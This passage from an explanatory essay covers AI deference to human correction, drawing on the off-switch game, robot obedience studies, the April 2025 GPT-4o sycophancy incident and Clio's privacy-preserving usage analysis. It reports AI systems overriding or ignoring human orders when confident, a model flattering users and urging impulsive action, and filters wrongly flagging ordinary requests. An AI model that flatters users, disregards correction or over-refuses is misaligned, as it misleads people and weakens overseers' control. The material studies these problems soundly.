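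Even then the robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. People also often changed course because of the robot, which made them harder to predict. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) allows for such reactions by estimating how closely a person is following a model in which human and robot influence each other. On real traffic data, this method was less cautious than traditional ones.

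### The off-switch game

A drone can usually respond to uncertainty by keeping its distance. Ana's assistant has no similarly safe option at midnight. If its forecast falls to 50%, it still has to either play the next episode or not, and either could be a mistake. But it can ask her, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine has a reason to ask.

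Their game is a small version of Russell's assistance game. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person, who knows U although the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose that she always decides correctly. Then proposing the action beats the robot's next best option by

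Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average gain when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

This is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because she allows the action in the good cases and stops it in the bad ones.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that another episode would be worth 2 to Ana, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −1. Playing it at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because she will refuse if the episode would be bad for her. The assistant would therefore gain 0.4 by asking, and would lose that 0.4 if it disabled its off switch and went ahead.

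A robot that is certain about U gains nothing from asking the person. If it also believes she might answer wrongly, it does better to ignore her. The robot's incentive to accept correction therefore depends on its uncertainty about U and its trust in the person's judgement.

### When the person's correction may be mistaken

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational person, who allows the action with probability

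π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·U))

(They define β the other way round, so zero means perfect rationality.) The table applies this formula to Ana's episode. Playing the episode at once is still worth 0.8.

| How reliable her answer is | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.20 | Ask |
| β = 3 | 1.18 | Ask |
| β = 1 | 0.95 | Ask |
| β = 0.5 | 0.73 | Play it at once |
| β = 0 | 0.40 | Play it at once |

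More generally, suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should defer exactly when

σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × P(she overrules its best guess)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the chance of her approval rises as the action gets better. The left side is large when the robot is very uncertain and her answers depend strongly on what is good for her. The right side is large when the robot has a strong opinion and she is likely to overrule it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

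Ana's errors at midnight are systematic, which changes the result. If present bias makes her say yes to every episode, asking is worth 0.8, the same as playing the episode at once, and wastes her time. She might say yes more readily to a cliffhanger she will regret than to an episode she will be glad she watched. Then π′ could be negative on average, and the condition cannot hold. The assistant should probably ask her at six instead, but it would do so only if it had a theory of when people err.

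A designer may not want a robot to weigh an order to stop in this way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats such an order as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task the robot is helping with.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers what she wants from all her orders so far, then does whatever seems best for her, even if that means disobeying the latest order. The paper proves that, with a correct model of her, the ideal version of this robot does better than one that always obeys, unless she never makes mistakes. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

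An incomplete model can reverse this advantage. When the simulated robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. It obeyed more than it needed to when the model included irrelevant things, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many possible motives rather than too few.

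Milli and colleagues also propose a test for motives missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any preferences it can represent would make each order the best choice. Suppose the assistant's model assumes that Ana judges programmes only by a weighted sum of their length and excitement. She can choose a short, dull programme, a long, exciting one, or one halfway between them on both counts. Whatever the weights are, one of the extremes must be at least as good as the programme in the middle. If she orders the middle one, something else probably matters to her, such as who is in it. An assistant that receives many orders like this should just obey.

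This test would not detect Ana's present bias. Her order to play another episode at midnight fits a model in which she prefers watching to sleeping, so the assistant has no reason to suspect that the model is missing anything.

### The cost of questions and of too much caution

The off-switch game has no penalty for asking, but Ana has to read each question and think about it. The assistant should ask only if the expected gain is greater than that burden. In the example above, asking gains 0.15 when β is 1, so it is worthwhile if the burden is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2. Forty questions a day with a burden of 0.1 each would add up to 4, twice what a good episode is worth to her. She might also start approving everything without reading it, which would make the important questions less useful.

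Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a rough indication of what each customer wanted. The robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the indication's accuracy warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that knew nothing about Ana's tastes could ask her before playing an episode, but it would have no basis for choosing which of thousands to suggest.

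### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer with millions of users also faces surprises that don't involve any one person acting strangely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

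OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them added a reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. (Experiments had already found that training on people's approval can teach a model to mislead them.)

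OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

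OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. This change made sycophancy more dangerous, because someone wondering whether to leave her job may act on flattery that someone looking for a recipe could ignore.

OpenAI said in its first statement, which Simon Willison quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's Model Spec. OpenAI had therefore written down a suitable aim but had not enforced it in training or launch tests.

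A wider forecast probably would not have prevented this. The trial suggested that people would like the new version, and those who tried it did. OpenAI mistakenly treated this as good evidence that the model was serving them well, and the trial could not expose the mistake because it mostly measured whether people liked the model. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' judgement block a launch even when the metrics look good.

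Restoring the old version was like keeping a safe distance, because it let OpenAI limit the harm before it fully understood the cause. But it came too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

### How developers look for unforeseen uses

A developer might notice a change in use earlier by studying people's conversations, but there are far too many to read, and they are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to get around both problems. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can explore without deciding in advance what to look for. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered their topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations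 cost about $49.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and then used Clio to look for risks it had not thought of. It did the same before that year's American elections. Clio also found a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam.

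Some of the findings showed that Anthropic had misunderstood its users. Its safety filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal information, and players of the game Dungeons & Dragons who were discussing how well their monsters fight.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine why people make a request or what they do afterwards. It also misses rare uses. Suppose an analyst samples 100,000 conversations and, to protect privacy, discards every group smaller than 50. A use that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about ten times in the sample, so it will be discarded. If 500 million people had one conversation each, that use would involve 50,000 of them. Anthropic drops the minimum group size for safety investigations and restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

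*CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries. Urania, a Google system, offers a stronger guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published results. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, sorting them into about 800 groups without looking at any images or prompts. They also mention a 2026 project that analysed 15 million de-identified interactions with language models to study how people use them at work and in daily life.

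The Google study is better at describing known uses than at finding unknown ones. Tucker-Ray and colleagues left out conversations that did not fit any of their five broad categories. They also kept recreational groups only if these matched trends they had already found in the press, on social media or in blog posts. They could easily have left out a use that nobody had foreseen.

A system like Clio might have alerted OpenAI that requests for personal advice were growing. OpenAI could then have tested how the new GPT-4o responded to them before releasing it. But the number of requests would not have shown whether the advice was good.

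### Surprises that still require an explanation

The drone doesn't need to know whether a walker is avoiding spilt coffee, looking for her keys or pacing during a phone call, because keeping away from her is safe in every case. Other surprises have no response that suits every cause. Suppose one evening Ana doesn't turn on the television or reply when the assistant asks about her alarm. The assistant should do nothing if she is out with her sister, ask fewer questions if she is tired of them, and ring her husband if she is ill. Lowering its confidence in its forecasts won't help it choose, and asking her again may not either. It needs some idea of why a person like Ana might go quiet, though even a rough one could be enough to make it check her calendar before it rings anyone.

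These methods are worst at handling errors that cause no surprise. An assistant that wrongly believes Ana prefers television to sleep will still predict her behaviour correctly on most nights. The choices she makes a day in advance could reveal the error, but only someone who already suspected this kind of mistake would think to check them.
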